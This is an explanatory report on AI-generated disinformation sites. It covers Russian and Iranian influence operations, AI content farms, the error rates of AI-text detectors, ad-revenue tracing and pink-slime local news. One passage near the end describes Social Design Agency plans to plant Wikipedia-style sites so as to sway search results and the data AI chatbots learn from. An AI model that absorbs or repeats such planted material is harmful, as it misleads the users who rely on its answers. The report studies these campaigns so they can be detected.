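On 10 November 2026, hackers published data from Dougan's computers that allow a partial check of the account above. CORRECTIV and The Insider had seen the data beforehand. Bernhard (2026) explains in *„Dein Kampf ist an der Informationsfront“* that CORRECTIV checked samples against other records and that one person confirmed sending Dougan an email found in the leak. The anonymous source said the data were incomplete.

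The leak provides strong evidence that the Center for Geopolitical Expertise, a Moscow think tank, paid for the early sites. *Hack Exposes Inner Workings of Russian Influence Operation „Storm-1516“* (Hock, 2026) reports that the think tank financed Dougan's work, and that in 2022 and 2023 his contact there, Yuri Khoroshevsky, regularly sent him proof of payments for running fake websites. Recorded Future had already named the think tank as a supporter of the network.

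The link to the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, is less direct. Lyndell (2026), in *Johnny on the spot*, describes Khoroshevsky as an officer in one of its units. But Faktenfackel's *CORRECTIV* (2026), a summary of CORRECTIV's investigation, notes that the leak does not prove his GRU role. The claim comes from a Washington Post report based on documents from a European intelligence service. Dougan told CORRECTIV that he advises the think tank, but denied being paid to run DC Weekly or taking money from a person named Yuri.

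The files also contain the program that Dougan wrote to produce articles in bulk. According to Faktenfackel, it filled more than 40 sites with thousands of articles, and its stored instructions tell the model to write as a "pro-Russian journalist". This confirms what Recorded Future had inferred from the forgotten prompts. The sites include supposed American local papers and sites in French, Ukrainian and Swahili, which fits the groups that Recorded Future attributed to Dougan in 2025.

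The program's list includes no German-language sites. Reuters' *Russia-linked AI websites aim to dupe German voters, study finds* (2025) reported that CORRECTIV and NewsGuard had called the German sites "Dougan's network" in January 2025. The leak contains no concrete trace of his involvement in them, and he denies it. The leak does include a message from November 2024 in which a contact saved as "Vlad FSB" suggests working on Germany before its election. The German government has attributed that campaign to the think tank, which could have used someone else to build the sites. Similar infrastructure and articles can show that sites belong to one operation, but they are less reliable for identifying who built them.

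On a slide from a November 2024 presentation, Dougan claimed to have launched 181 websites that May. Recorded Future found 120, or about two-thirds, which gives a rare estimate of how many sites its analysts missed. Dougan may have exaggerated to impress his sponsors, in which case the analysts found a larger share.

### What AI made cheap

The sums in the leak are small. One receipt from August 2022 is for 108,000 roubles (then about €1,500) "for August and the equipment". In 2025 Dougan complained of a budget of about $3,000 a month. Lyndell describes him as broke for much of his time in Russia, and in July 2022 he needed a friend's money to show the bank balance required for a residence permit. It is unclear which of the network's expenses these payments covered, and the influencers and videos may have had separate budgets.

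Generative AI helps explain how one person could run so many newspapers for so little money. The best evidence comes from DC Weekly, because it switched to AI around 20 September 2023. Wack and colleagues found that the site published 2.4 times as many articles per day after the switch as it had during the busier part of the earlier period. They used that baseline because the site had slowed down in the two months before the switch. In a survey experiment, the AI-assisted articles were as persuasive as the older ones. The researchers can't rule out that something else changed at the same time, and they had no information on costs.

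They also report that the site's range of topics widened. For each article, they estimated the probability pᵢ of each of 28 topics and calculated the entropy,

H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

which is zero if an article has a single topic and increases as it mixes more of them. The average rose from 0.29 to 0.45. However, this measures variety within each article, and a site could publish narrowly focused articles on every subject under the sun and still score zero. The change in sources is more convincing evidence. Before the switch, DC Weekly took its stories from a few highly partisan sites. Afterwards it could translate Russian state media and give mainstream reports the slant it wanted.

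Even before AI, DC Weekly's operators could produce text easily by copying other people's articles and replacing the name of the source. AI made it easy to produce text that looks original, which matters more for a hundred sites than for one. If a hundred newspapers print identical articles, anyone can find them by searching for a sentence, but gnidaproject found that a model had rewritten the same material separately for each German site. AI also made it easy to invent journalists and branding.

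This supports the view that technical infrastructure is now the hardest part of the operation to disguise. Two sites may have no sentences in common but still share a server, email address or picture files. Every site also needs a web address and a server, so some company could always disconnect it.

Domains and hosting don't appear to limit how many sites the network can run. The operators bought about 120 domains in three days and put 35 American newspapers on one server. At $10 each, the price given by the owner of the South Florida Standard, the roughly 240 domains in the German batch and the later 2025 total would cost about $2,400, which is less than one month of Dougan's budget, and mirrors cost nothing extra.

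Readers are much harder to get. In early June 2024, Recorded Future found that hardly anyone was sharing the AI-written articles and that human-made stories did much better on social media. The human-made stories need actors or faked videos, paid articles to cite, and influencers to spread them. One American influencer told CNN that he had received $100 several times for sharing such material. For the Kenya story, somebody paid a South African news site 12,000 rand (about €620) for one article, enough to buy some 60 domains.

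## AI content farms and the limits of detecting AI authorship

Since a language model writes most of the articles on CopyCop's sites, an investigator could look for machine-written text instead of examining domains and servers. This approach has some of the political appeal of infrastructure analysis because, although a program has to read each article, it doesn't have to judge whether the article is true or whose side it takes. Several groups now look for sites this way. Most of the sites they find are AI content farms, which publish large amounts of machine-written text with little human editing, usually for advertising income.

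### NewsGuard's list

NewsGuard, the company whose ratings Pereira and colleagues used, began in 2023 by searching for phrases that chatbots often produce. It checked the results with a text classifier and counted 49 sites in seven languages, according to Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *The rise of AI-generated news websites*. This kind of search finds only sites whose operators don't read the text before publishing it.

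In March 2026 NewsGuard (2026) announced a faster system, built with Pangram Labs, which sells AI-detection software. The software flags news sites on which "a substantial portion" of the content appears to be AI-generated, and NewsGuard's analysts review the results and remove false positives. NewsGuard lists a site only if it also doesn't clearly disclose its use of AI and would look to an average reader like the work of human journalists. Advertisers can use the list to keep their ads off these sites.

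The list had 3,006 sites at its launch. Sadeghi, Dimitriadis and colleagues gave the same number five days later in *Tracking AI-enabled Misinformation*, for sites in 16 languages. NewsGuard said it was adding 300 to 500 sites a month, which would bring the total to about 5,400 to 7,000 by mid-November.

That pace is new. O'Connor (2024), in *Watch Out*, put the count at 1,121 in November 2024, so the list grew by an average of only about 118 sites a month over the next 16 months. Operators are probably building sites faster, and the new software is probably also finding more of those that already existed. According to The Decoder's *AI spam websites flood the web with false information*, NewsGuard says the real number is likely much higher because detection is imperfect.

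NewsGuard's announcement gives no percentage for "substantial" and no error rate for the software or the analysts. An error rate would be hard to measure. An analyst can see whether a site discloses its use of AI and whether its reporters exist, but a finished paragraph rarely contains proof of who wrote it, and there is no equivalent of a spam trap to collect text known to be AI-generated.

The threshold matters because the other two criteria exclude few real newspapers. Nearly any newspaper looks like the work of human journalists, and Russell and colleagues found that newspapers rarely disclose their use of AI. The tracker by Sadeghi and colleagues also requires strong evidence that a site publishes without significant human oversight, which would exclude many of these papers. The launch announcement omits this condition.

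Aerts (2026), in *Nearly 50% of press releases are now AI-written*, reports for Pangram that 48% of the releases on PR Newswire in June contained AI-generated text, about double the rate a year earlier. Pangram has an interest in high numbers. But if the figure is right, and half the items in the laid-off Marlow Falls reporter's paper are press releases, about a quarter of its items could contain AI text even if she writes the rest herself and has never used a chatbot. NewsGuard would have to decide whether a quarter is "substantial".

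### Fifteen thousand sites in French

The French journalist Jean-Marc Manach has a much longer list, which had grown to more than 15,000 French-language sites by July 2026. *He's found 15 000+ fake AI news sites* (Jordaan, 2026) describes how it began in early 2024, when Google Alerts kept sending him to news sites he had never heard of. He discovered that their journalists didn't exist and that their articles were translations from outlets such as Politico and Euronews, or AI paraphrases of other people's reporting.

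NewsGuard's March list was only a fifth as long as Manach's list of French sites, even though it was not limited to French sites. The counts may differ because the two teams used different definitions, because they put different amounts of effort into examining French sites, or because NewsGuard missed many sites. Finding out which would require comparing the lists site by site. Whatever the reason, a count of AI news sites depends as much on how the search was done as on how many such sites exist.

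Fewer than 300 operators run most of the sites in Manach's inventory, through link farms, which are groups of sites that link to one another to rise in search results. If "most" means more than half, these operators have over 25 sites each on average. This is the inventory's most useful finding for infrastructure detection, because one confirmed site could lead to many others, as it did with CopyCop. But an operator with 50 sites of paraphrased football news may be a nuisance without running a disinformation campaign.

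### Judging a whole site

Detectors of AI text make many mistakes on web pages, which are full of menus, lists and privacy notices. He, Govindan and Madhyastha (2025), in *Did I Just Browse A Website Written by LLMs?*, a conference poster, reduce these mistakes by judging a site as a whole:

1. They take a random sample of the site's pages and extract the main text.
2. They discard short texts, lists, tables and passages that the site repeats, until at least 15 pages of ordinary prose remain.
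3. A detector called Binoculars scores each page by how well two language models can predict its words, since machine-written text is usually more predictable.
4. They summarise the scores by their deciles, the nine values that divide them into ten equal groups, so a few odd pages can't decide the result.
5. A simple classifier uses those nine numbers to decide whether AI wrote most of the site.

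The team tested the method on 60 human-written sites and 60 generated by commercial AI website builders. It classified all 120 correctly, even when it was trained on company sites and tested on personal ones, or the reverse.

A perfect score on so few sites is weak evidence that the classifier makes no errors. When the researchers ran it on 1,315 sites from web archives that date entirely from before ChatGPT, it wrongly flagged 16 (1.22%). A detector with that false-positive rate would classify 60 human-written sites without a mistake almost half the time (0.9878⁶⁰ ≈ 0.48).

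The 1.22% makes it possible to correct the other results. With recall r, false-positive rate f and base rate π (here the share of sites that really are machine-written), the classifier flags a share q = rπ + f(1−π) of all sites. Solving for π gives

π = (q − f) / (r − f)

In a random sample of 10,479 archived sites from 2020 to 2025, the classifier flagged 4.30%. Assuming perfect recall, the real share would be about 3.1%, and more than a quarter of the flags would be wrong. He et al. say that the errors come mainly from pages that slipped past their filters, and that they can eliminate these errors.

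Machine-written sites were more common among those people were likely to come across. The team searched Bing for the titles of 2,000 WikiHow articles, and the classifier flagged 9.96% of the 10,232 sites it could assess. It couldn't assess another 6,804, mainly because of permission and connection problems. Among archived sites that first appeared in 2024 or 2025, it flagged about 10%. Older sites can also be machine-written. *How Three Brothers Built an AI Slop Empire* (Harrison Dupré and Christian, 2026) reports that operators also buy established news sites and refill them with AI text.

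Many of the search results fell between the two classes, with some pages that looked human-written and others that looked machine-written. The classifier would label CopyCop's sites based mostly on their rewritten news, not their few invented stories. It also needs 15 pages of prose to label a site, so it can only work after the site has launched.

### When a quarter of the web qualifies

The poster's figures cover only sites that AI mostly wrote, but far more pages contain at least some AI text. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (October 2026), Visokay, Pan and colleagues analysed 5.1 million pages from web archives covering 2019 to 2026. They estimate that about 24% of pages in August 2026 contained text that AI had written or edited. The share rose by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that.

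This estimate is more reliable than a plain count of flags. The team used two detectors and a statistical model that works like the formula above but uses separate error rates for different kinds of pages. Pages from before 2022, when hardly anyone was publishing AI text, helped show how often each detector was wrong. The error rates varied a lot. The open version of Pangram's detector raised fewer false alarms than Binoculars on .gov and .edu sites but more on .com sites. Binoculars caught only 15% of the machine-written texts in a non-English benchmark.

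Most of the growth came from obscure sites. Visokay and colleagues sorted domains into six tiers by how many important sites link to them. In the top tier, which includes the Internet Archive and Harvard, 11.6% of pages contained AI text, compared with 27.5% in the bottom tier. The two lowest tiers, which account for about 79% of the increase, consist of small businesses, clubs and personal sites, including a Swedish rabbit breeder, a dog-walking service in Louisville and a pizza restaurant.

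Small, legitimate websites already resemble new disinformation sites in their infrastructure because they have few links and were often cheap to build. Their owners presumably now use chatbots to write their "About" pages, which makes the text similar too.

Suppose that every disinformation site uses AI text and that software can recognise AI text perfectly. A detector that flags every site with AI text would then have 100% recall, but its false-positive rate would equal the share of ordinary sites that use AI text. The table applies this to a million sites, of which 100 are disinformation sites, as in the earlier worked example.

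| Ordinary sites with AI text | Highest possible r/f | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 9,999 | 1.0% |
| 10% | 10 | 99,990 | 0.1% |
| 24% | 4.2 | 239,976 | 0.04% |
| 40% | 2.5 | 399,960 | 0.03% |

At the current pace, the share of pages with AI text would reach 40% in the summer of 2028. The share of sites with at least one such page is probably higher already. More accurate AI-text detectors cannot reduce the false alarms, because the legitimate sites they flag do contain AI text. PREDATOR found much stronger evidence of spam using registration records alone, with a detection rate 200 times its false positive rate.

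AI text can still be useful as an extra clue. In live use, about 5% of the sites flagged by Hounsel and colleagues' classifier were flagged correctly, which is odds of 1 to 19. If all of those sites used AI text, and the wrongly flagged sites used it no more often than other sites do, checking for AI text would multiply those odds by 4.2 and raise the precision to about 18%. That would save a reviewer a lot of work, but the advantage shrinks each year as more honest people use AI.

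In *Echoes of Automation*, Ansari, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ran over 40,000 news articles from 2020 to 2024 through three detectors and counted an article as AI-generated only if at least two agreed. The share of local outlets' opinion pieces flagged this way was ten times as high in 2023 and 2024 as in 2020 to 2022, while major outlets changed the least. Some of the flagged items from radio and other broadcasters were weather forecasts and subscription notices that apparently came from older templates. Even when two detectors agree, then, they can mistake templated text for a language model's output, and a small-town news site is likely to publish plenty of both.

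NewsGuard has linked 358 of the 3,006 sites on its list, or 12%, to CopyCop. That share is too low to treat AI content farms in general as propaganda, but it is far higher than 100 in a million. At a base rate of 12%, the example detector with 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate would be right about more than 90% of the sites it flagged. NewsGuard may have added some of the 358 only after other investigators exposed them, so the share among newly found farms may be lower. Still, the list could be a sensible place to look for related infrastructure, much as MANTIS looks around servers with a bad record.

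### Traces in the code

An operator can use a language model to build the website as well as write the articles, so the site's code may contain traces of the model. In *PHISHGEN*, Ji, Kim and colleagues (2026) looked for such traces in phishing pages. They used hundreds of prompts to have 14 models imitate the login pages of Amazon, Facebook, PayPal and Wells Fargo, and obtained about 28,000 pages that displayed properly.

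The pages were highly uniform. When the researchers grouped near-identical screenshots for each model and brand, the largest group held 73% of them on average, and 97.8% for GPT 4.1's imitations of Amazon. Among 64 phishing kits that criminals had used against the same brands, the figure was 20.3%. The code also showed patterns. The models copied most of a page's structure and the look of its buttons, but routinely left out details of the text in its forms, such as the font and line spacing. They reproduced the brand's name on 84.4% of pages but its logo on only 18.2%.

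Some of this uniformity comes from the experiment. All the pages in each comparison imitate the same original, and the researchers regenerated 9,383 of them with more detailed instructions after finding missing brand elements or wrong layouts, which may have made them more alike. Uniformity also varied by model. For uncensored models, the kind CopyCop's operators probably use, the largest group held between 47.6% and 81.6% of the pages.

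Part of the finding could well apply to news sites. If an operator uses the same model to generate fifty news sites and doesn't edit them, their layouts may be similar enough for a program to group them, even if the sites share no servers or text. This would help an investigator who has already confirmed one of the sites.

The more specific traces are less promising. A newspaper's front page has no login form, and an invented newspaper has no genuine logo that a model could reproduce incorrectly. Doppelganger's sites do copy real ones, but the operators took the original source code, so a model had nothing to reconstruct. CopyCop's sites run on WordPress, where a ready-made theme determines most of the code and the model supplies only the articles.

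Ji and colleagues also had no reason to include honest websites built by a model, which a detector would have to avoid flagging. Wix can generate a complete site in minutes for free, as He and colleagues note. If a dog-walker uses the same model as a propagandist, both sites may show the same coding patterns, since code can at best reveal which tool made a page. Ji and colleagues did not study hosting or domain registration, so their work provides no evidence on whether AI-built sites differ in those respects.

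### Following the advertising money

Most content farms exist to earn money, and the advertising accounts they use leave evidence on their sites. *AI slop websites rise fivefold with GEO optimization* (Flynn and Fischer, 2026) reports that monthly ad requests on AI slop pages rose from 184 million in January 2026 to 834 million in September. To get paid, a site's owner opens an account with an advertising network and puts the network's code on each page, usually with an account number. Many sites also publish their account numbers in a file called ads.txt, so that advertisers can check who is allowed to sell the ad space. A program can collect these numbers without analysing the articles, but only once the site is online.

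An operator who uses one advertising account for forty sites links all forty. Using a separate account for each would avoid this, but may require a separate identity and somewhere to send the ad revenue. This makes an advertising account harder to replace than a $10 domain.

However, sites that share an identifier don't always have the same owner. *The Devil is in the Details* (2023) describes "identifier pooling", which can send advertising revenue from reputable domains to notorious ones with objectionable content. It reports that earlier studies underestimated the problem by a factor of 15. A respectable newspaper could appear to belong to the same network as a disinformation site.

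CheckFirst has made the most ambitious use of advertising data so far. *The Kremlin's Digital Pirates* (Nelly P., 2026) describes an earlier stage of the work, in which custom software followed over 100,000 ads on 131 Eastern European websites for five months and revealed which companies were behind them. The November 2026 investigation, "Poisoning the mind", covered 45,931 advertising transactions between January and October. CheckFirst and journalists from seven countries identified more than 180 disinformation sites that earned money through the ad networks AdNow, AdsKeeper and MGID, according to *More than 180 websites spreading disinformation in Europe earned ad revenue* (The Insider, 2026).

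The journalists examined 92 of the sites in detail and found at least six groups, aimed mainly at readers in Romania, Ukraine, the Czech Republic, Poland and Armenia. The operators used at least 34 fake Facebook pages to send people to sites that looked like real news outlets. They relied heavily on AI for their content, which exaggerated Russian military successes and Ukrainian losses and misrepresented what Western politicians had said about peace talks.

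The investigators think the main motive may be advertising revenue, even though all this looks like a Kremlin campaign. That is plausible, because operators paid per visitor have good reason to publish whatever gets clicks, and dramatic war news does. The ad networks' own loyalties are a separate matter. AdNow's founder used to work in public relations for United Russia, Russia's ruling party. MGID and AdsKeeper officially have Ukrainian owners, but the Romanian outlet Snoop says they serve Russian interests (Ilie, 2026, *INVESTIGAȚIE Fraude medicale online în interesul Rusiei*). Payments can show which company funds a site, but not whether the site's owner favors a side in the war.

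Somebody still had to read the sites to establish that they were spreading disinformation. Honest publishers can carry ads from the same networks, so the false-positive rate can't be calculated from the 180 sites alone. Judging how strong a clue the ads are would require counting those publishers too.

Advertising data is practical to use because advertisers can act on it without taking a site offline. They can avoid any site they dislike without proving that an article is false, which is why NewsGuard can sell its list with an undefined threshold. A wrongly listed newspaper would stay online but could lose income without being told why, and a small one might not survive that. The method would hurt commercial operators most. A Moscow think tank paid Dougan's bills, and a site like the Marlow Falls Courier could run no ads.

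## Campaigns that do not need a new domain

Buying domains in large batches helped expose CopyCop's operators. Other campaigns in 2026 reached readers through websites founded by others, or without a website at all, so monitoring new domain registrations would not have detected them.

### Invented writers in real newspapers

OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published on 8 October 2026, describes an Iranian campaign that used seven fake journalists. The operators wrote biographies presenting most of them as American freelancers, set up social media profiles for some of them and offered their articles to real publications. Nearly 100 articles appeared between July 2025 and October 2026, mostly in small and midsize outlets, as Antoniuk (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*.

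Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises the Washington Post's coverage, reports at least 20 outlets in the campaign, while Antoniuk reports roughly a dozen. Perhaps only one of the counts includes outlets that reprinted an article. The summary also calls the articles AI-generated, which may be an overstatement. *Iran's Borrowed Faces* (Mina, 2026) reports that the operators gave ChatGPT English drafts, asked it to compare them with an outlet's submission guidelines, and had it suggest changes and write the email to the editor. It is unclear how much of each draft a person had written.

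The Port St. Joe Star, a weekly in Florida, ran one column by "Ervin B. Hoskins". The publisher did not check who Hoskins was because the column came through PeaceVoice, an organisation that had supplied the paper for years.

Infrastructure features are useless here because the Star's site belongs to a real newspaper, and a classifier would be right to label it as one. Printing the column didn't change the site's domain, certificate or server. Even if a detector noticed such articles, a registrar would have no sensible way to act on them. Middle East Monitor, a British outlet, published at least 21 articles under four of the invented names, according to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026), and suspending its domain would also silence its real contributors.

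Hoskins claimed to be American, but the location data on his social media accounts pointed to Iran. Meta removed his Instagram account in August, a month before the Star ran his column. Iran Journal's *Erfundene Journalisten* (2026) notes that the name "Michael Harrison" had come up as early as March, when Meta stopped an Iranian campaign. *Іранські фейки, що створені ШІ, ативно публікуються в американських інтернет-виданнях* (Сизов, 2026) reports that OpenAI's online checking tool identified Hoskins's portrait as made with the company's own software.

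An editor could check all of this without deciding whether the war with Iran was a mistake. These checks are as content-neutral as looking up a domain's creation date, and they reveal more about deception. Mina observes that the campaign misled readers about who was writing, not necessarily about the war. But identity checks can also exclude dissidents who write under false names. PeaceVoice responded by tightening its rules on AI-written submissions, which seems to address the wrong problem, because an honest freelancer may well polish a draft with ChatGPT and a better-staffed campaign could manage without it.

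OpenAI had better evidence than any editor because it could read the operators' prompts. The operators wrote them mainly in Persian and used VPNs to hide their location. No AI company would have that evidence about a campaign that runs a model on its own servers, as CopyCop apparently does.

### An old domain with a new owner

Brown Brothers Media, a commercial publisher, bought struggling news sites, including VegOut, Silicon Canals and Space Daily, and filled them with AI-written articles credited to invented experts. Dupré and Christian (2026) report in *That Company That Buys Struggling News Sites* that most of its traffic seemed to come from Google and that its articles often took the top places in Google News's "For You" tab.

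A working domain keeps its creation date, links from other sites and old credibility ratings when it gets a new owner, so it would look like an established outlet to a detector. (If a domain expires and somebody registers it again, it gets a new creation date.) Carragher and colleagues advise trusting a prediction only when a domain has many incoming links, but the previous owner earned those links if the domain has been transferred.

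A sale can leave other traces, such as a move to a different server, new advertising account numbers, or an advertising account shared by several previously unrelated titles. It is unclear whether the Brown Brothers titles showed any of these changes. An honest buyer would make the same changes, since a newspaper group that rescues a failing weekly will probably move it to the group's own servers.

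A sudden rise in output is another clue, and a program can count articles without judging them. Some invented figures illustrate how much this might help. Suppose that in a given month content farms take over one in 1,000 established news sites, that 90% of those sites change servers, and that 2% of all other sites do too. Only about 4% of the sites that change servers will then be content farms. If 60% of the converted sites also double their output, compared with 2% of the others that moved, the odds rise thirtyfold, and about 57% of the sites that show both changes will be content farms. The real figure would probably be lower, because a publisher who rescues a newspaper may also hire reporters and publish more. Still, a change of server could be a practical basis for choosing which old sites to watch.

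A domain can also be old but previously unused, like those of the three Doppelganger copies that Alethea described. An unused domain gathers few links and no ratings, so a detector with access to web archives or traffic data could distinguish it from the domain of a real outlet of the same age.

Journalists, not a detector, exposed Brown Brothers. When Dupré and Christian first asked Google about the sites, it gave them only a generic comment and seemed to take no lasting action. That appeared to change after they published their investigation, and by 30 September 2026 Brown Brothers had stopped publishing, at least for the time being. Google could cut off the sites' readers without taking the sites offline, which gave it more influence over Brown Brothers than a registrar would normally want to use.

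### Borrowed logos without a website

NewsGuard's *Hijacking Trusted Media Brands* calls the impersonation of real news outlets Russia's favourite disinformation tactic against the West, and reports that its use rose by 850% in a year. The figure does not show how many of the fakes used a website. Campaigns can post a video with a broadcaster's logo, or an image of a made-up headline, directly to X or Telegram without one.

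Searching new domains for newspapers' names will not find a fake news report that appears only on social media. The newspaper can still disown the report, but it has to hear about it first, and social media posts have no equivalent of the public certificate logs. The platform holds most of the remaining technical evidence, such as where an account's owner logs in from and which accounts posted a video first.

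Some deceptions spread through real news sites without imitating any outlet. OpenAI's October report also covers a Russian operation in Latin America, whose members used ChatGPT to write reports for their superiors. They said they had posed as a regional education authority in Peru and tricked schools into holding activities about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera, a nationalist whose movement killed Poles and Jews in the Second World War. NPR found that a Peruvian outlet had reported one such event. After a Polish outlet covered it too, a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament suggested an entry ban for Bandera's supporters. OpenAI considers this the widest-reaching influence operation it has come across.

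Even when a campaign has websites, most people may encounter its stories elsewhere. *Russia's wiki warfare tries to distort reality, documents show* (Baker and Bengani, 2026) describes leaked assessments by Social Design Agency, the Moscow company behind many of Doppelganger's copies. The agency counted 86 million views for one false story about President Zelensky, 10 million of them from posts by 19 "project contractors", and 10.6 million views for a story about Armenia's prime minister, 2 million of them from posts by 17 contractors. The totals may be inflated, but if the proportions are roughly right, other people's posts produced over 80% of each story's views. Removing a web page after the story had spread would then have achieved little.

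### Reference sites for search engines and chatbots

Social Design Agency still uses websites. Baker and Bengani of Bloomberg examined 73 leaked files from May 2023 to April 2026. The files include plans for news outlets, sham think tanks and Wikipedia-style reference sites meant to influence search results and chatbots' answers. A German plan dated 15 January 2026 refers to 200,000 web pages the operators had already created. It sets monthly targets of editing 100 articles and using edited articles to "train" six AI platforms, but it does not name the sites.

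A proposal dated 14 April, less than eight weeks before Armenia's election, describes a copy of Wikipedia that would attribute invented crimes to a leading politician. The agency wanted to host it in Turkey to hide the Russian connection. Baker and Bengani found three sites that fit the description: spyurk.cyou, sevan.info and khachkar.info. All three dated from January, shared an IP address and contained Russian-language pages copied from Wikipedia.

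The evidence that these sites belonged to the agency is good but circumstantial. The company that hosted spyurk.cyou had an office in Turkey. Websites run by a group that works with the agency credited pictures to spyurk.cyou, although the same pictures were available elsewhere. However, the sites are about three months older than the proposal.

Infrastructure can help find sites like these because they need domains and servers. Baker and Bengani used historical DNS records to confirm that 42 other websites visible in the agency's screenshots had existed. Nearly all had used a single Russian IP address, which also appears in the leaked files. Without such a lead, a detector looking for fake newspapers would probably miss the Armenian sites. Two are named after a lake (Sevan) and a carved stone cross (khachkar), and the third is a copy of Wikipedia. Hounsel and colleagues' classifier might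 reasonably have put all three in its "other" class.

The hosting provider suspended the sites on 9 June, two days after the prime minister decisively won the election. A late suspension may matter even more when a campaign also targets chatbots, because taking a page offline does not remove its influence on a model already trained on it. Katerina Sedova, a former US State Department official, told Bloomberg that she worries most about smaller languages, because AI companies may lack the specialists to keep manipulative sources out of their training data.

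So far this is mainly a worry about the future, as Baker and Bengani report no case of a chatbot repeating material from the three sites. Jacob Rogers, a lawyer at the Wikimedia Foundation, doubts that copies of Wikipedia can last, because they need many editors to stay up to date. A language model could perhaps do some of that work, but the copies would still have to compete with the real Wikipedia in search results.

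The case of IBI, a Russia-linked think tank, also suggests that a respectable-looking website achieves little by itself. OpenAI reported in August 2026 that IBI's site contained copied and misattributed academic work, and that the campaign around it seemed to have reached relatively small audiences. The site stayed online after it was exposed, and was still adding content when the Council on Foreign Relations' *The influence operation that ran on borrowed reputations* described it.

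### Whether monitoring only moves campaigns elsewhere

If operators can switch to new domains or do without them, monitoring might only move campaigns around. Carnegie Endowment's *Bots Without Borders* (2026) takes roughly this view of Russian propaganda. It argues that because the system's parts are replaceable, damage to its digital infrastructure is not weakening Russia's influence. The twelve Doppelganger sites that returned within a day of the American seizure fit this view. The more hopeful view is that every replacement takes money and effort, so a campaign under constant pressure has to publish less.

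The cost depends mostly on how quickly operators lose their domains. To keep n sites online at a price of c dollars per domain, when each domain lasts L days on average, an operator has to spend

cost per day = n·c / L

The table applies this to 94 sites, the size of CopyCop's German batch, at $10 per domain.

| Average life of a domain | Cost per 30 days |
|---|---|
| One year | $77 |
| 90 days | $313 |
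| 30 days | $940 |
| One week | $4,029 |

Replacing 94 domains every 30 days would take nearly a third of Dougan's monthly budget of about $3,000, and replacing them about every nine days would take all of it. If domains cost $2 each, they would have to be taken down within two days for replacements to use up the budget. Takedowns of disinformation sites have been far slower, so replacing domains costs very little. The Armenian sites lasted about five months, and the American government seized Doppelganger's domains more than two years after the campaign began.

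The formula leaves out the work of setting up each site, though a script can do much of it. It also leaves out the readers, incoming links and search rankings that a site loses with its domain. These are harder to replace, and losing them would hurt an established site much more than one that nobody reads.

Spam and phishing provide some evidence, but not enough to settle the question. Blocklists were presumably one reason the .bond buyer spent over $1 million on domains, so they imposed a real cost, but the buyer was evidently willing to pay it. Nosyk and colleagues found fewer phishing domains where registration was restricted, but they compared registrars and top-level domains over the same period. The data could look the same if every criminal a strict registrar turned away had gone to a lax one. To tell the difference, researchers would need to count all phishing attacks before and after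 a registrar changed its rules.

Moving from its own websites to other people's newspapers probably does reduce the number of articles a campaign publishes. The Iranian operators placed about 100 articles in 16 months, roughly six a month, whereas 74 of CopyCop's German sites published 443 posts in a single day. The Iranians had to adapt their articles to particular outlets and get most of them past an editor. If monitoring forced every campaign to work this way, much less disinformation would be published.

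According to NPR, OpenAI found that the campaigns placing false stories in established outlets seemed to reach a wider audience than those relying on fake social media accounts. Antoniuk reports that one of the outlets the Iranians used had nearly 2 million Facebook followers, though few of them may have seen the articles. AI has also made this approach easier. Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, told NPR that a few years ago an Iranian operation would have struggled much more to write English that legitimate outlets would publish.

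There is also no sign that domain monitoring drove the Iranians to use newspapers. OpenAI said that this campaign and the Russian one closely resembled complex operations from before generative AI, with AI making some of the work easier. Placing articles under false names is an old method that gives operators access to a newspaper's existing readers. Ben Nimmo, an investigator at OpenAI, said in 2024 that AI helps operators produce more material but does not solve their main problem, distribution, as Michigan Public (2024) reported. Monitoring new domains can make it more expensive to run a hundred fake newspaper sites that have no readers, but it has much less effect on a campaign that reaches readers another way.

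## Partisan sites posing as local news, and the rights of lawful publishers

A fake local news site with few readers can still reach people through a chatbot. On 30 October 2026, days before the US midterm elections, NPR reported on websites of unknown origin that posed as local news outlets and favoured Democratic candidates for the House of Representatives. ChatGPT used them as sources in its answers, while Google's products did not promote them.

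A detector that examines only domains, certificates and servers may be unable to tell whether a Russian agency or an American political group built a partisan site posing as local news. A Russian agency's site would be much like CopyCop's, but an American group's may be lawful, and a government that wanted it removed would have to overcome the First Amendment's protection of speech and the press.

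### American networks with the same habits

Researchers call partisan sites that pose as local news "pink slime", after a meat additive. The Markup's *Could this mysterious California news site influence the 2026 election?* (2026) explains that such sites don't produce outright false news but fall short of basic journalistic standards, often by hiding their connections to other organisations.

Political groups were imitating news sites long before they had language models. In 2014 the National Republican Congressional Committee ran news-style pages attacking Democrats and identified itself as the payer in a box at the very bottom. Its spokesman told Michigan Public (2014) that these were "real political attack websites" and that voters could tell them from news.

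The largest known network formed around a company called Metric Media. *Hundreds of ‘pink slime’ local news outlets are distributing algorithmic stories* (2019), a study by Columbia Journalism School's Tow Center published in Columbia Journalism Review, found at least 450 sites in the network, with names like the East Michigan News and the Hickory Sun. Metric Media had set up 189 of them within a year. In two weeks those 189 published over 15,000 different stories, but only about a hundred carried a human reporter's byline. The rest were press releases or articles that programs generated from public data, such as petrol prices.

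The Tow Center linked the sites through shared infrastructure, much as Recorded Future later linked CopyCop's. All 450 sites used only about 25 IP addresses, and supposedly unrelated companies shared web analytics accounts. By August 2020 the network had over 1,200 sites.

Democrats have such networks too. Axios' *Democrats' swing-state local news ploy* (2022) counted at least 51 sites, with names like the Milwaukee Metro Times and the Mecklenburg Herald, that mixed local sports with slanted political stories. Courier Newsroom, a Democratic-aligned company founded in 2019, is harder to classify. It runs news sites in several states and employs reporters who write under their own names, so whether it belongs in this category depends on how much a news site should disclose up front about its politics and funding.

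Before the 2026 midterms, the Tow Center found over sixty sites in Ohio that looked like local news but belonged to partisan networks. Columbia Journalism Review's *Ohio midterms prove “pink slime” news is bipartisan* describes one from each side. The Buckeye Bulletin has ties to a conservative donor group in California. TiffinOhio.net belongs to a company registered at a Chicago apartment, and Democratic groups spent more than a million dollars on Facebook ads for its stories. The site credits some articles to four reporters whose identities the researchers could not verify. The article also cites NewsGuard research in which almost half of the leading chatbots' answers to questions about the midterms used pink-slime sites as sources.

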